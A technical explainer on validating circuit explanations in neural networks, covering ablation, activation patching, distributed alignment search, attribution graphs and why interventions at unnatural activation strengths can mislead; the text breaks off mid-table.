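# Validating circuit explanations of neural networks: interventions at unnatural activation strengths and spurious mechanisms

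## What is a circuit explanation, and how does an intervention test it?

A neural network turns an input into an output through millions or billions of simple arithmetic steps. A training procedure, not a programmer, adjusts the numbers in those steps until the outputs are good. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out afterwards which internal computations produce a given behaviour. One typical result is a circuit explanation, which consists of a list of some of the network's parts, a role for each, and the claim that these parts together produce the behaviour. Researchers test this claim with interventions, which are deliberate changes to some of the network's internal numbers while it runs. They then check whether the output changes as it should if the explanation is correct.

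### Inside a transformer

Most circuit research concerns transformers, the architecture of current language models. A transformer splits its text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and keeps one vector for each token position. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model and a favourite subject of circuit research, the vector has 768 entries; in larger models it has several thousand. A stack of layers modifies these vectors one layer at a time. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from one token position to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Heads and MLPs do not overwrite the vector. They add to it, and the running total is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the stream after layer $\ell$ as

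$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\big(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k)\big)$$

where $h_0$ is the vector for the input token and $h'_k$ is the stream after layer $k$'s attention heads have added their output. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step.) Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can take out one component's contribution and leave the other terms in place, at least until later layers react to the change. After the last layer the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every possible next token. These scores are logits, and a higher logit means a more probable token.

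An activation is any number or vector that the network computes while processing an input. A single entry of an activation vector is usually hard to interpret because it responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in the space of activations, or sometimes single units, that they take to represent something, such as the colour blue. How far an activation extends along a feature's direction measures how strongly the feature is present. Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary.

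The nodes of a network's full graph are heads, MLPs or features, and its edges are the routes by which one node's output feeds into another. A circuit is the subset of nodes and edges that is thought to produce a particular behaviour. The best-known example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied a task called indirect object identification. GPT-2 small completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and the paper traced this behaviour to 26 attention heads. Some of these heads detect that "John" occurs twice. A later group uses that signal to keep the final heads from attending to "John", and the final heads copy the remaining name, "Mary", into the output.

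They measured the behaviour by the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 such sentences, which puts the odds for the right name against the wrong one at about 35 to 1. The measure has stayed popular because components add to the residual stream, so their effects on the logit difference also roughly add. Probabilities lack this additivity. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. However, the logit difference also rises when an intervention merely damages the model and makes it less confident in the wrong answer.

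### Removing a part

The simplest intervention is ablation, which removes a part's contribution by overwriting its activation with something uninformative. Zero ablation replaces the activation with zeros. Wang and colleagues got noisy results from this, and suspected it was because zero is an arbitrary value and later parts may rely on the average level of a signal as a constant offset. They used mean ablation instead, which replaces the activation with the part's average over a reference set of inputs. The average preserves whatever is constant across the set and erases whatever varies, so the choice of set matters. An average over the original sentences would have kept the information that some name occurs twice, since that is true of all of them, so Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names.

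Resample ablation replaces the part's value with the value it had on another input. The part has therefore produced the replacement value before, whereas it may never produce an average.

### Swapping activations between runs

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the usual form, which takes three runs. In the clean run, the model processes the original prompt, and the researcher stores its activations. In the corrupted run, the model processes a similar prompt that differs in one key detail and leads to a different answer. In the patched run, the model processes the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one activation with its stored clean value. If the model now gives the clean answer, that activation was sufficient to carry the detail.

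Nanda's *Attribution Patching* applies this to the store sentence. In the clean prompt, John gives the bag, so the answer is "Mary". The corrupted prompt makes Mary the giver, which changes the answer to "John". Nanda patches the residual stream one layer and position at a time. In the early layers, only the patch at the second mention of the giver restores "Mary". Around layers 7 and 8, the effective position shifts to the last token of the prompt, because certain heads have moved the information there.

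Patching can also run in the opposite direction, by putting a corrupted value into a clean run to see what breaks. Heimersheim and Nanda call this "noising" and call restoring a corrupted run "denoising", and they warn against treating the two as mirror images. Suppose a part C produces its output only when parts A and B both supply their signal. Restoring A alone in a corrupted run does not restore the behaviour, because B still has its corrupted value, while corrupting A alone in a clean run destroys the behaviour. If either A or B is enough for C, restoring A restores the behaviour, and corrupting A does no visible harm because B still supplies its signal. Denoising therefore tests whether the patched activations are sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether they are necessary to maintain it, so a part can pass one test and fail the other.

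Patching in either direction cannot detect the parts of the model that respond to what the two prompts share. For example, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds the parts that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but not the parts that determine that the answer should be a country. Strictly, the result holds only for the kinds of prompt that the researcher tried.

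An ordinary patch affects every later component that uses the altered activation. Path patching sends the new value to only one chosen recipient. Suppose component A influences the output C, and component B takes input from A. A may act on C only through B, or it may act on C directly while B amplifies or dampens the signal. Ordinary patching gives the same result in both cases, according to Heimersheim and Nanda, but path patching distinguishes them.

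Steering needs no second run at all. The researcher adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the activation, or rescales the feature where it already occurs. If an input activates a feature with direction $\phi$ at strength $a$, a steering factor $s$ changes the activation from $h$ to

$$h' = h + (s-1)\,a\,\phi .$$

Setting the factor $s$ to 0 removes the feature, and setting it to 1 changes nothing. The formula sets no upper limit on $s$, and published experiments have used values as high as 15.

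### Testing a whole algorithm

Some explanations not only list a circuit's parts but also propose an algorithm with named variables. An interchange intervention, which is a form of activation patching, tests this kind of explanation. A researcher takes a base input and a source input, and works out what the algorithm should return for the base if one variable is set to its value on the source. The researcher then runs the network on the base, replaces the activations that are supposed to represent that variable with those from the source, and checks whether the network's output matches the prediction.

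The difficulty lies in "corresponding", as a toy network from Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, makes clear. The network receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should return "true" only if both are 1. It computes two hidden numbers,

$$h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2,$$

and returns "true" if their sum exceeds 1.8. It gets all four cases right. The proposed algorithm stores the first input in one variable and the second in another, then combines them with AND. Take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, and swap the first variable. The algorithm now returns "true". In the network, the obvious counterpart is to replace $h_1$ with its source value, 0.60. But 0.60 + 0.94 is 1.54, which is below 1.8, so the network returns "false" and the hypothesis seems to fail.

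It fails only because the swap used the wrong coordinates. The network's weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, so each hidden number mixes both inputs. Rotating the pair back recovers $x_1$ and $x_2$. If we swap only $x_1$ and rotate forward again, the hidden numbers become 0.60 and 1.28. Their sum is 1.88, and the network returns "true", as predicted.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) automates the hunt for such coordinates. In the notation of Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, with their "target" renamed "base", the patched vector is

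$$\hat h = \mathcal{A}^{-1}\big((I-D)\,\mathcal{A}(h_{\text{base}}) + D\,\mathcal{A}(h_{\text{source}})\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is an invertible change of coordinates, a rotation in the original method, and $D$ is a diagonal matrix of ones and zeros that picks out the coordinates assigned to the variable. Read from the inside out, the formula transforms both activations, takes the chosen coordinates from the source and the rest from the base, and transforms the result back. DAS keeps the network's weights fixed and trains only $\mathcal{A}$, by gradient descent, so that the patched network gives the answers that the algorithm predicts. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the two agree:

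$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{network's output after swap } i = \text{algorithm's output after swap } i\big].$$

Geiger and colleagues tried this on a small network that judges whether two pairs of objects stand in the same relation (both equal, or both unequal). A learned rotation reached 100% accuracy, while the best assignment they found by searching over groups of individual neurons reached 60%.

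### Scoring a circuit

A circuit without a full algorithm gets a different kind of score. Suppose the logit difference is 4 on clean prompts and 0 on corrupted prompts with unrelated names. A researcher now runs the clean prompts, leaves the circuit alone, and overwrites everything outside it with values from the corrupted run. The logit difference comes out at 3. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, compute faithfulness as

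$$f = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing intact})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{nothing intact})} = \frac{3-0}{4-0} = 75\%.$$

The corrupted run defines a score of zero because every part has its corrupted value when none is left intact. The score depends on that baseline. If the corrupted prompts had swapped the two names instead of introducing new ones, the baseline would be near −4, and the same result of 3 would score 7/8, or 87.5%.

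The term goes back to Wang and colleagues, who proposed three criteria for their 2022 circuit. Later work has kept the names of these criteria but changed the formulas. Here $M$ is the model, $C$ is the circuit, and $F$ is the average logit difference when everything outside the circuit is mean-ablated.

They measured faithfulness as the gap between the model's score and the circuit's, $|F(M) - F(C)|$, which should be small. The gap was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's score of 3.56. However, a circuit can have a small gap and still omit relevant parts of the model. If a model contains two identical mechanisms and either one can do the task alone, a circuit with just one of them looks perfect on this measure.

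Completeness addresses this case. It requires the gap $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ to be small for every subset $K$ of the circuit, meaning that circuit and model should still match after both have lost the same parts. If the model has two mechanisms that do the same job and the circuit contains only one, removing that one breaks the circuit, but the model still works using the other. There are too many subsets to check them all, so Wang and colleagues tested a sample. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps, but the circuit failed their strictest test, a search for the worst case, which found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the full model's score $F(M)$.

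Minimality means that the circuit contains no unnecessary nodes. For each node $v$ in the circuit, there should be some set $K$ of other nodes such that removing $v$ after removing $K$ has a large effect, measured by $|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$. Every node passed, though some only barely, with an effect of about 1% of the original logit difference.

Researchers still disagree about what a faithfulness score should measure. Some heads lower the logit difference, so a circuit that omits them can produce a larger one than the full model does. Mueller and colleagues note that some researchers look for only the parts that help with the task, while others look for every part that affects it, whether helpful or harmful. They therefore split the score into two. One sums $f$ over circuits of many sizes, and the other sums the distance of $f$ from 1.

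### The assumption underneath

All these tests assume that the internal state an intervention creates is one the model could plausibly be in. Grant and colleagues state this assumption explicitly and add that researchers often leave it untested. The activations a model produces on ordinary inputs, without intervention, form its natural distribution. If an intervention pushes the model outside that distribution, we may learn little from its response about how it normally works.

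The toy network has four possible inputs and hence four natural hidden states: (0, 0), (0.94, 0.34), (−0.34, 0.94) and (0.60, 1.28). The failed swap produced (0.60, 0.94), which is not a natural state, although each of its values occurs in one. The successful swap produced a natural state. Geiger and colleagues also use the network to illustrate what an intervention is. On the input (0, 1), they set $h_1$ to 1.34, which flips the output to "true". The flip works as an illustration, but it would be poor evidence about what $h_1$ does in normal operation, because $h_1$ never naturally exceeds 0.94.

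The assumption also explains the preference for values from real inputs. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* repeats an argument from the work that introduced causal scrubbing, a resampling test. According to that argument, replacing activations with zeros or averages takes a model too far from activations it could actually have.

The same 2023 paper also reports that there was little agreement at the time on which values to write in. Some projects used zeros, some used averages, and others copied values from real inputs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, points out that even a copied value that is natural in the clean run may not fit the corrupted context around it.

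Zhang and Nanda offer some evidence that the way a prompt is corrupted can change the conclusion. They compared replacing a key word with a similar one and adding heavy random noise to the word's vector. In factual recall experiments on the larger GPT-2 XL, noise made the peak effect of the MLP layers two to five times as high as word replacement did. In the store-sentence task, noise made one first-layer head look harmful, although on clean prompts that head helps to detect the repeated name. The noise had largely removed the head's normal attention pattern. Zhang and Nanda call this tentative evidence that noise takes the model off its natural distribution, and recommend word replacement.

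### Three claims that one experiment can blur

"This circuit produces the behaviour" can mean at least three things: that the circuit can change the output, that it does change the output on natural inputs, or that it does so by the route the explanation describes. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) traces some failures of interpretability methods in deployment to mismatches between the question the evidence addresses and the one the claim implies.

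Steering alone shows only that a direction can change a model's behavior. For example, Barez and colleagues discuss a direction in the residual stream that pushes a language model towards or away from refusing requests. This effect does not show that the direction is the only or complete way the model represents refusal.

To claim that a part matters on natural inputs, a researcher needs interventions that keep activations close to values the model normally produces, on prompts of the kind the claim covers. Of the methods above, noising with well-matched prompts comes closest to this. If replacing one head's activation with an ordinary alternative value breaks the behaviour, the model was relying on that head in that run. If the behaviour survives, the result is harder to interpret, because a backup component may have compensated.

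The route is the hardest part to establish. Nanda's patching experiment shows where the information about the giver travels, but he notes that it does not show what the model computes from it. Patching would give the same results whether the heads in layers 7 and 8 carry the information that a name occurred twice or carry the name itself, with a later part of the model working out which names to exclude.

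Geiger and colleagues found a similar ambiguity with DAS. They tested a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word. They found coordinates that seemed to encode whether one word entails the other ("taxi" entails "car"), with an interchange accuracy of 100%. A second, finer search then split those coordinates almost perfectly into one set for the first word and another for the second. The coordinates stored the two words rather than the entailment relation between them, and the interchange accuracy had not distinguished these two possibilities.

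*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) tests whether models causally use internal structure related to a cue, in a controlled setting where the cue changes a model's decision. The study located such structure and recovered information about the cue, but in the main analysis of three models, every apparent sign of causal use failed the control designed for it. A later extension produced one result that passed, on one measure in one model, but an audit found that the interventions behind it had been unequal in size.

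## Why do researchers push activations past their natural strength?

Researchers push activations past their natural strength mostly because gentler interventions often leave the output unchanged. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published circuit tracing, a method for finding circuits. Its tests routinely push features to strengths the model does not reach by itself. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method and tries it mainly on an 18-layer research model called 18L. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. Strong interventions are needed partly because the method finds circuits in a simplified copy of the model, and researchers have to use interventions to show that those circuits exist in the original too.

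### A stand-in for the model

Ameisen and colleagues train a second network, a transcoder, to imitate the MLPs with features that are easier to interpret than single neurons. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder takes what goes into an MLP and predicts what comes out, so its features describe a step of the computation. In the cross-layer version, each feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and adds to the predicted MLP output at that layer and every later one. If $x^\ell$ is the stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations $a^\ell$ and the predicted MLP output $\hat y^\ell$ are

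$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell x^\ell\big), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

JumpReLU returns its input if it exceeds a positive threshold and zero otherwise, so a feature's activation is never negative. Training rewards accurate predictions and penalises having many features active at once. The largest transcoder for 18L has 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. Haiku's has 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%.

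Replacing all the MLPs with these predictions gives a replacement model, which is a rather poor copy of the original. The best replacement model for 18L picks the same next token as 18L about half the time, on a test set restricted to tokens that 18L gets right with less than 80% confidence. Errors in one layer feed into the next and grow.

For any particular prompt, though, researchers can correct the copy's errors. They record the transcoder's error at each layer and position and add it back as a constant. They also hold the attention patterns (how much each head draws from each earlier token) and the rescaling factors fixed at their values from the original run. This local replacement model reproduces the original's activations and outputs on that prompt exactly. Because it is built to match, the match is no evidence that the two compute in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare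 it to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere. An intervention moves the model away from the point where the match is guaranteed.

### Attribution graphs and their gaps

Once attention and rescaling are fixed, features affect one another linearly. The direct effect of a source feature $s$ on a target $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

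where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ is a fixed weight that sums over all the linear routes between them. A source with activation 2 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 1 to the target's input, and all such contributions together make up the input exactly. This is also cheap to compute. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, an open-source implementation, point out that some earlier methods needed a separate run of the model for every feature they removed, while faster ones estimated the effects from gradients and lost accuracy. Here a single backward pass gives the exact direct effect of every earlier node on a target. The effect is exact for the local copy, that is.

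The nodes and edges for one prompt form an attribution graph. It contains the active features, the input tokens, the likely outputs and the error nodes, which stand for the errors that the researchers added back. Error nodes feed into other nodes, but nothing feeds into them and nobody can interpret them. According to *What Is the Functional Role of SAE Errors*, an Alignment Forum post, such black boxes undermine the whole purpose of looking for interpretable circuits. That is a little strong, since Ameisen and colleagues find recognisable mechanisms in graphs that contain error nodes. But the objection is right about one of their examples, in which Haiku refuses a malware request with scrambled spelling. Almost every node on the scrambled words is an error node, so the graph cannot show what triggered the refusal.

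Holding attention fixed leaves another gap, because the graph can't show why heads attend to particular words. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The graph contains an edge from the first "Sally" to the output, but it omits the interesting part, which is why the heads attended to that word. Small models do this with heads that attend to whatever followed the previous "Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts where this gap made their graphs essentially useless. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published cases come from that quarter.

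Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. An automatic pruning step cuts the number of nodes by a factor of about ten and reduces the behaviour explained by roughly 20%, but it often leaves hundreds of nodes. Researchers then group features by hand into supernodes if they play the same role on that prompt. For example, three features respond to the word "digital" in different spellings and contexts. Researchers combine them into one supernode if the prompt only requires knowing that the word starts with D.

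### Testing a graph on the real model

The main worked example is a made-up acronym. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", 18L continues with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, one from each word that supplies a letter of "DAG". Features for "Digital" excite features that promote a D in the right position ("say D_"), features for "Analytics" excite "say _A", and "Group" has a similar path. These paths lead to "say DA_" and "say DAG", and then to the output. Other features represent that the text is inside an acronym and that the N is already there. "National" hardly affects the output in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues guess that it acts mainly on attention patterns, an effect the graph cannot show.

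To test whether 18L itself works like this, researchers change the activation of a supernode in the model and observe the effect on later supernodes and the output. This is awkward with cross-layer features, because each one adds to many layers. Adding the change at every layer as the model runs risks counting it twice. For example, the output of the layer 3 MLP may already reflect the change at layer 2 when the researchers add the layer 3 share on top.

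Researchers use constrained patching to prevent double counting. They choose a range of layers, compute in advance what the MLPs in that range would output with the feature changed, and hold the outputs at those values. The MLPs respond freely only after the last layer of the range, and attention patterns stay fixed throughout. The choice of range matters because patching overwrites any knock-on effects inside it. For example, the "Analytics" feature affects the output mostly through the features "say _A", "say DA_" and "say DAG", which are in layer 13 and beyond. These features can react if the range ends before layer 13, but a range that covers them all blocks the effect through them.

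In the main experiment, the researchers set every feature in a supernode to the negative of its original value, a steering factor of −1. Inhibiting each word's features inhibited the matching letter features, and "say DA_" fell when they inhibited either "Digital" or "Analytics", as the graph implies. But inhibiting "say _A" or "say DA_" had only a minor effect on the output. An effect from "say _A" appeared when they changed the factor to −5. They explain that this supernode contains one feature, while "say D_" contains six, and that it influences the output only through "say DA_".

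That explanation is plausible. But the first test barely detected the role that the graph assigns to "say _A", and the researchers then increased the strength until the test detected it clearly. The same procedure might have produced the same result if the role had been an artefact of the copy.

### How far past natural strength?

Setting a feature to zero often fails to change the model's prediction meaningfully, so Ameisen and colleagues set it to a negative multiple of its original value. When they add a feature that was not active on the prompt, they often give it an activation well above its typical level. They acknowledge that their choice of steering factors is "somewhat ad-hoc and empirically driven".

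The experiments on Haiku follow the same pattern. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Lindsey and colleagues inhibit groups of features by setting them to negative multiples of their activations. To make Haiku produce a synonym instead of an antonym, they inject synonym features at six times their activation on a prompt that asks for a synonym, which they call "unnatural strength". According to Grant and colleagues, the factor of 15 mentioned earlier also comes from the Haiku experiments.

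A negative multiple is unnatural in a stricter sense than a large positive one. JumpReLU never returns a negative number, so no input could give a transcoder feature the value that a factor of −1 assigns to it. The full activation vector may still be typical, since other features and the error terms also contribute along the same direction. The only way to tell is to compare the altered vector with natural ones.

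Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the features often do play the roles shown in the graph, but that strong interventions are needed because the experiments capture the mechanism incompletely. They also note that a graph often contains many features with similar roles, so a single feature is usually only a partial contributor to the mechanism. And because constrained patching has to stop at some layer, a feature's entire effect is hard to measure. On this view, a factor of −5 compensates for the parts of the mechanism that the intervention misses.

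### The arithmetic of two contributors

A sum of two terms shows what a strong intervention can and cannot establish. Suppose features A and B both support an answer, each contributes 1, and the model gives the answer if the total is above 0.5. If we multiply A by a steering factor $s$, the total is

$$\text{output} = sA + B = s + 1 .$$

Without an intervention, the total is 2. Removing A ($s = 0$) leaves 1, and the model still gives the answer. Multiplying A by −1 brings the total to 0, and the model stops giving the answer. Multiplying A by −2 brings the total to −1, which is evidence against the answer.

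The last result shows that A can outweigh B, but not that the model needed A. We already know from the result at zero that it did not, at least while B was there. The total reaches zero at a factor of $-B/A$, which measures how large the rest of the support is compared with A. If B contributed 3, we would need a factor of −3.

A third feature that contributes only 0.1 would bring the natural total to 2.1. Multiplying that feature by −20 would bring the total to 0 again. In a purely additive system, any feature with a non-zero effect can change the answer if the researcher is free to choose the factor. So we learn very little from an intervention's success unless we also know the factor used. If a summary gives only the direction of the effect, readers can't distinguish a major contributor that flips the answer at −1 from a minor one that needs −20.

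Real models are additive only up to a point, and large factors introduce effects that the sum leaves out. One of these is a hidden pathway, which is inactive on natural inputs but responds to the intervention. There is some evidence that 18L contains connections that could form such pathways. Millions of features share one residual stream, so almost every pair has some weight between them, whether or not the model uses it. Ameisen and colleagues sampled 1,000 features and checked about 150 million tokens for pairs that were ever active together. Even among the largest positive weights, beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion linked features that were never active together in those tokens. The researchers treat this as suggestive, since the sample may have missed texts where such a connection matters. An unused connection does no harm in normal operation, but it may not stay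 unused if we drive its source feature to several times its usual activation or inject that feature into a context where it never occurs.

### The case for using force

When either of two parts is enough to produce the output, the gentler test can miss both, as noising does. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) describes this as a general weakness of counterfactual methods, which test whether an effect would still have occurred without a given cause. In the example above, a researcher who ablates one feature at a time would conclude that neither A nor B matters, although together they produce the entire output.

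Ameisen and colleagues raise the same objection to necessity as a criterion. They often see several mechanisms working in parallel, and they want to identify these even when no single one is necessary. Multiplying a mechanism's activations by a negative factor makes its contribution visible.

We can also do this without pushing any individual feature outside its natural range, by removing A and B together, which lowers the total from 2 to 0. Zero is an ordinary value for a transcoder feature, because almost all of them are at zero on any given token, though having both at zero in this context may still be unusual. But this method requires knowing about B. If we don't know which features back each other up, we have to try combinations, and 30 candidates have over a billion subsets, so turning up one factor takes much less computation.

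A better argument for strong interventions is that their effects are often specific. If multiplying activations by −1 or 6 only damaged the model, we would expect errors of every kind, but in several experiments the changes were much narrower.

One of them concerns addition in Haiku, which appears to compute 36 + 59 along parallel paths, one for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When the researchers applied a factor of −1 to the last-digit features, the whole last-digit path weakened and the size path stayed mostly intact. When they inhibited the feature for a number ending in 6, Haiku confidently answered 98. The tens digit is still right, and 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9, as if the model had added the remaining 9 to itself. By the same logic, inhibiting the feature for 9 should have given 92, from 6 + 6, but Haiku answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues caution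 against reading too much into these digit patterns.

A second experiment helps check whether an injected feature simply forces its own word into the output. Haiku was writing a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it" and whose second ends in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the line break, before the second line began. Lindsey and colleagues inhibited these features and injected one for "green", at one token position after another. Only the intervention on the line break changed the probability of the final word. If the injected feature were simply forcing its word into the output, we would expect it to work at other positions too, particularly near the end of the line. In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" made the line end with the injected word in 70% of cases.

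In the synonym experiment, researchers asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They inhibited the antonym features and injected synonym features found on an English prompt, and Haiku gave a synonym in the appropriate language each time. As they increased the strength of the injection, the synonym replaced the antonym at about four times the features' original activation in all three languages. This consistency is good evidence that the languages share a mechanism.

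It also means that the swap did not change the answer at 1× the original activation, the strength at which these features occur when Haiku is asked for a synonym. The output at 6× is compatible with two explanations. The researchers may have found only some of the features that normally lead Haiku to give a synonym, as Ameisen and colleagues would suspect. Or Haiku may normally rely on something else, and these features can substitute for it only when they are amplified enough.

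The strength a swap requires can be informative. On the Dallas prompt, replacing the "Texas" features with "California" features made Haiku answer "Sacramento". Swaps needed larger injections when the injected features did not represent a US state. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that such features fit less naturally into the circuit that was already running. If that is right, we would learn more from a table of the minimum factor for each swap than from the list of successes.

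### Results that could hardly have come out otherwise

Some confirmations are worth less than they look, whatever the steering factor. Suppose that in the graph feature A excites B, B excites C, and C makes a word more likely. The edge from A to B measures how strongly the vectors that A adds to the stream overlap with the direction B responds to. If we now inhibit A in the real model, with attention fixed, B's input changes by that same overlap times the change in A. For an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5, a factor of −1 lowers B's input by

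$$(1 - s)\, a_A\, w_{A \to B} = 2 \times 2 \times 0.5 = 2 .$$

The researcher already used these numbers to compute the edge. Ameisen and colleagues write that steering experiments are "nearly forced" to confirm such direct effects, and are guaranteed to confirm them if the intervention runs up to the layer where B takes its input. The effects further along, on C and on the output, are the real test.

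In the acronym example, the drop in "say D_" after inhibiting "Digital" adds little to the edge already drawn between them. The drop in the probability of "DAG" is evidence about 18L itself, because the effect passes through several intermediate features. Lindsey and colleagues list two ways in which later effects can depart from the graph: mechanisms that the graph omits may overwhelm a direct effect, or an indirect effect in the graph may not exist in the real model. They therefore regard changes in the model's output as the most important evidence.

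The choice of layer range also introduces a bias. For each supernode in the acronym experiment, the researchers picked the range that produced the largest drop in the output. The best result from a search is larger than a typical one, and the gap grows with noise. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groupings before measuring any effects, so they could not fit those to the results. But researchers could still fit the explanation to the data by adjusting the factor and the layers afterwards. Ameisen and colleagues themselves call the validation very coarse. It changes several features at once and checks only whether the effects go in the right direction, although the graph gives a numerical prediction for every edge.

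Iterative patching is an alternative to constrained patching that recomputes the features inside the range after each change. It captures the knock-on effects there, but errors build up as the activations are repeatedly encoded and decoded, and it tests any one edge less precisely. The library by Hanna and colleagues uses iterative patching by default and offers constrained patching as an option. Two researchers could therefore apply the same factor to the same feature and get different results because they used different patching methods.

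### Checks without the extra force

Ameisen and colleagues also ran more systematic tests that did not rely on overcompensation. In two of them, they used a steering factor of 0, which removes features without reversing them.

For the first, they took 20 prompts, ablated every feature in turn and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. They then compared this change with each feature's influence on the output according to the graph, summed over all paths. Influence predicted the effect of ablation better than the direct edge to the output did, so the longer paths in the graph contain real information. Both predicted the effect better than the feature's activation alone.

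The second test, again on 20 prompts, measured effects between pairs of features. The researchers ablated the upstream feature over a range of three layers, starting at the layer where it takes its input, and recorded the change in the downstream feature relative to its original activation. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, was 0.72 between graph influence and this change, so pairs with higher influence in the graph tended to show larger effects in the model.

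That figure is respectable but easy to overinterpret. The influences can be ranked correctly even if their estimated sizes are wrong. The test also used absolute values, because the influence measure has no sign, so an edge that is excitatory in the graph but inhibitory in the model would count as a success. And some of the pairs must be direct connections, which the method is almost certain to confirm. A harder test would compute the correlation using signed values and only indirect pairs.

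The third test compared the local replacement model with 18L as a whole. The researchers made the same change to both, at a single token position, and measured how similar the resulting changes were in later layers. One layer later, the cosine similarity was about 0.8 and the normalised squared error about 0.4. Even if the replacement model's predicted change had the ideal length, a cosine of 0.8 would leave a normalised squared error of $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$, so most of the early error probably comes from the predicted change having the wrong direction.

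Errors compound further from the intervention. The predicted direction of the change gets gradually worse, and its predicted size can be badly wrong. Larger transcoders predict the size less accurately than smaller ones, so smaller reconstruction errors evidently do not guarantee better predictions of an intervention's effects. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the size errors arise because the copy holds the rescaling step fixed, whereas the real model recalculates it after an intervention, which limits how far a change can grow.

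They acknowledge that these measurements seem at odds with the success of their individual experiments. The two are easier to reconcile because they test different things. An individual experiment usually tests for an effect in the right direction, on a group of features, at a layer and strength the researchers selected. The comparison with 18L measures how well the copy predicts the whole vector, which it does reasonably well for a few layers after an intervention and much worse many layers later. The model's output, which Lindsey and colleagues consider the best evidence, is often many layers away from the intervention.

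## What happens inside a model when an activation leaves its natural range?

If a transformer were linear, making an intervention ten times stronger would make its effect ten times larger. The units inside the MLPs, the attention heads, and the normalisation steps that rescale the residual stream all break this proportionality. Training adjusts these components only on natural activations, so it doesn't directly shape how they behave outside that range.

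### Thresholds, saturation and normalisation

An MLP unit adds its weighted inputs to a constant called the bias and passes the sum through an activation function. The simplest, ReLU, returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose a unit has a weight of 0.1 on some feature and a bias of −0.5, and the feature never exceeds 3 on natural inputs. The feature alone can raise the sum to −0.2 at most, so the unit outputs zero. If a researcher multiplies an activation of 3 by 6, the sum rises to 1.3 and the unit adds its output to the residual stream. Multiplying by a negative factor can also activate units that the feature normally inhibits.

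An attention head fails differently, by saturating. It computes a score for each token it could draw from, and the softmax function turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. With two tokens, a score gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring token 73% of the attention, and a gap of 5 gives it over 99%. Widening the gap further changes almost nothing, and the head has practically stopped carrying information from the other token. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) found that the effect of scaling up the keys, the vectors a head uses to score tokens, saturated almost at once, whereas steering more layers increased the effect gradually. The circuit-tracing experiments on 18L held attention patterns fixed, which avoided the problem but also blocked any legitimate response by the heads.

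Normalisation rescales the stream to a standard length before each attention or MLP block and again before the logits. (Most versions also apply some learned constants, which we can ignore here.) Take a stream vector of length 10 and add a direction at right angles to it with strength $s$. After rescaling to length 1, the two parts have lengths

$$\text{added direction} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{100+s^2}}, \qquad \text{original vector} = \frac{10}{\sqrt{100+s^2}} .$$

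| Strength $s$ | Added direction | Original vector |
|---|---|---|
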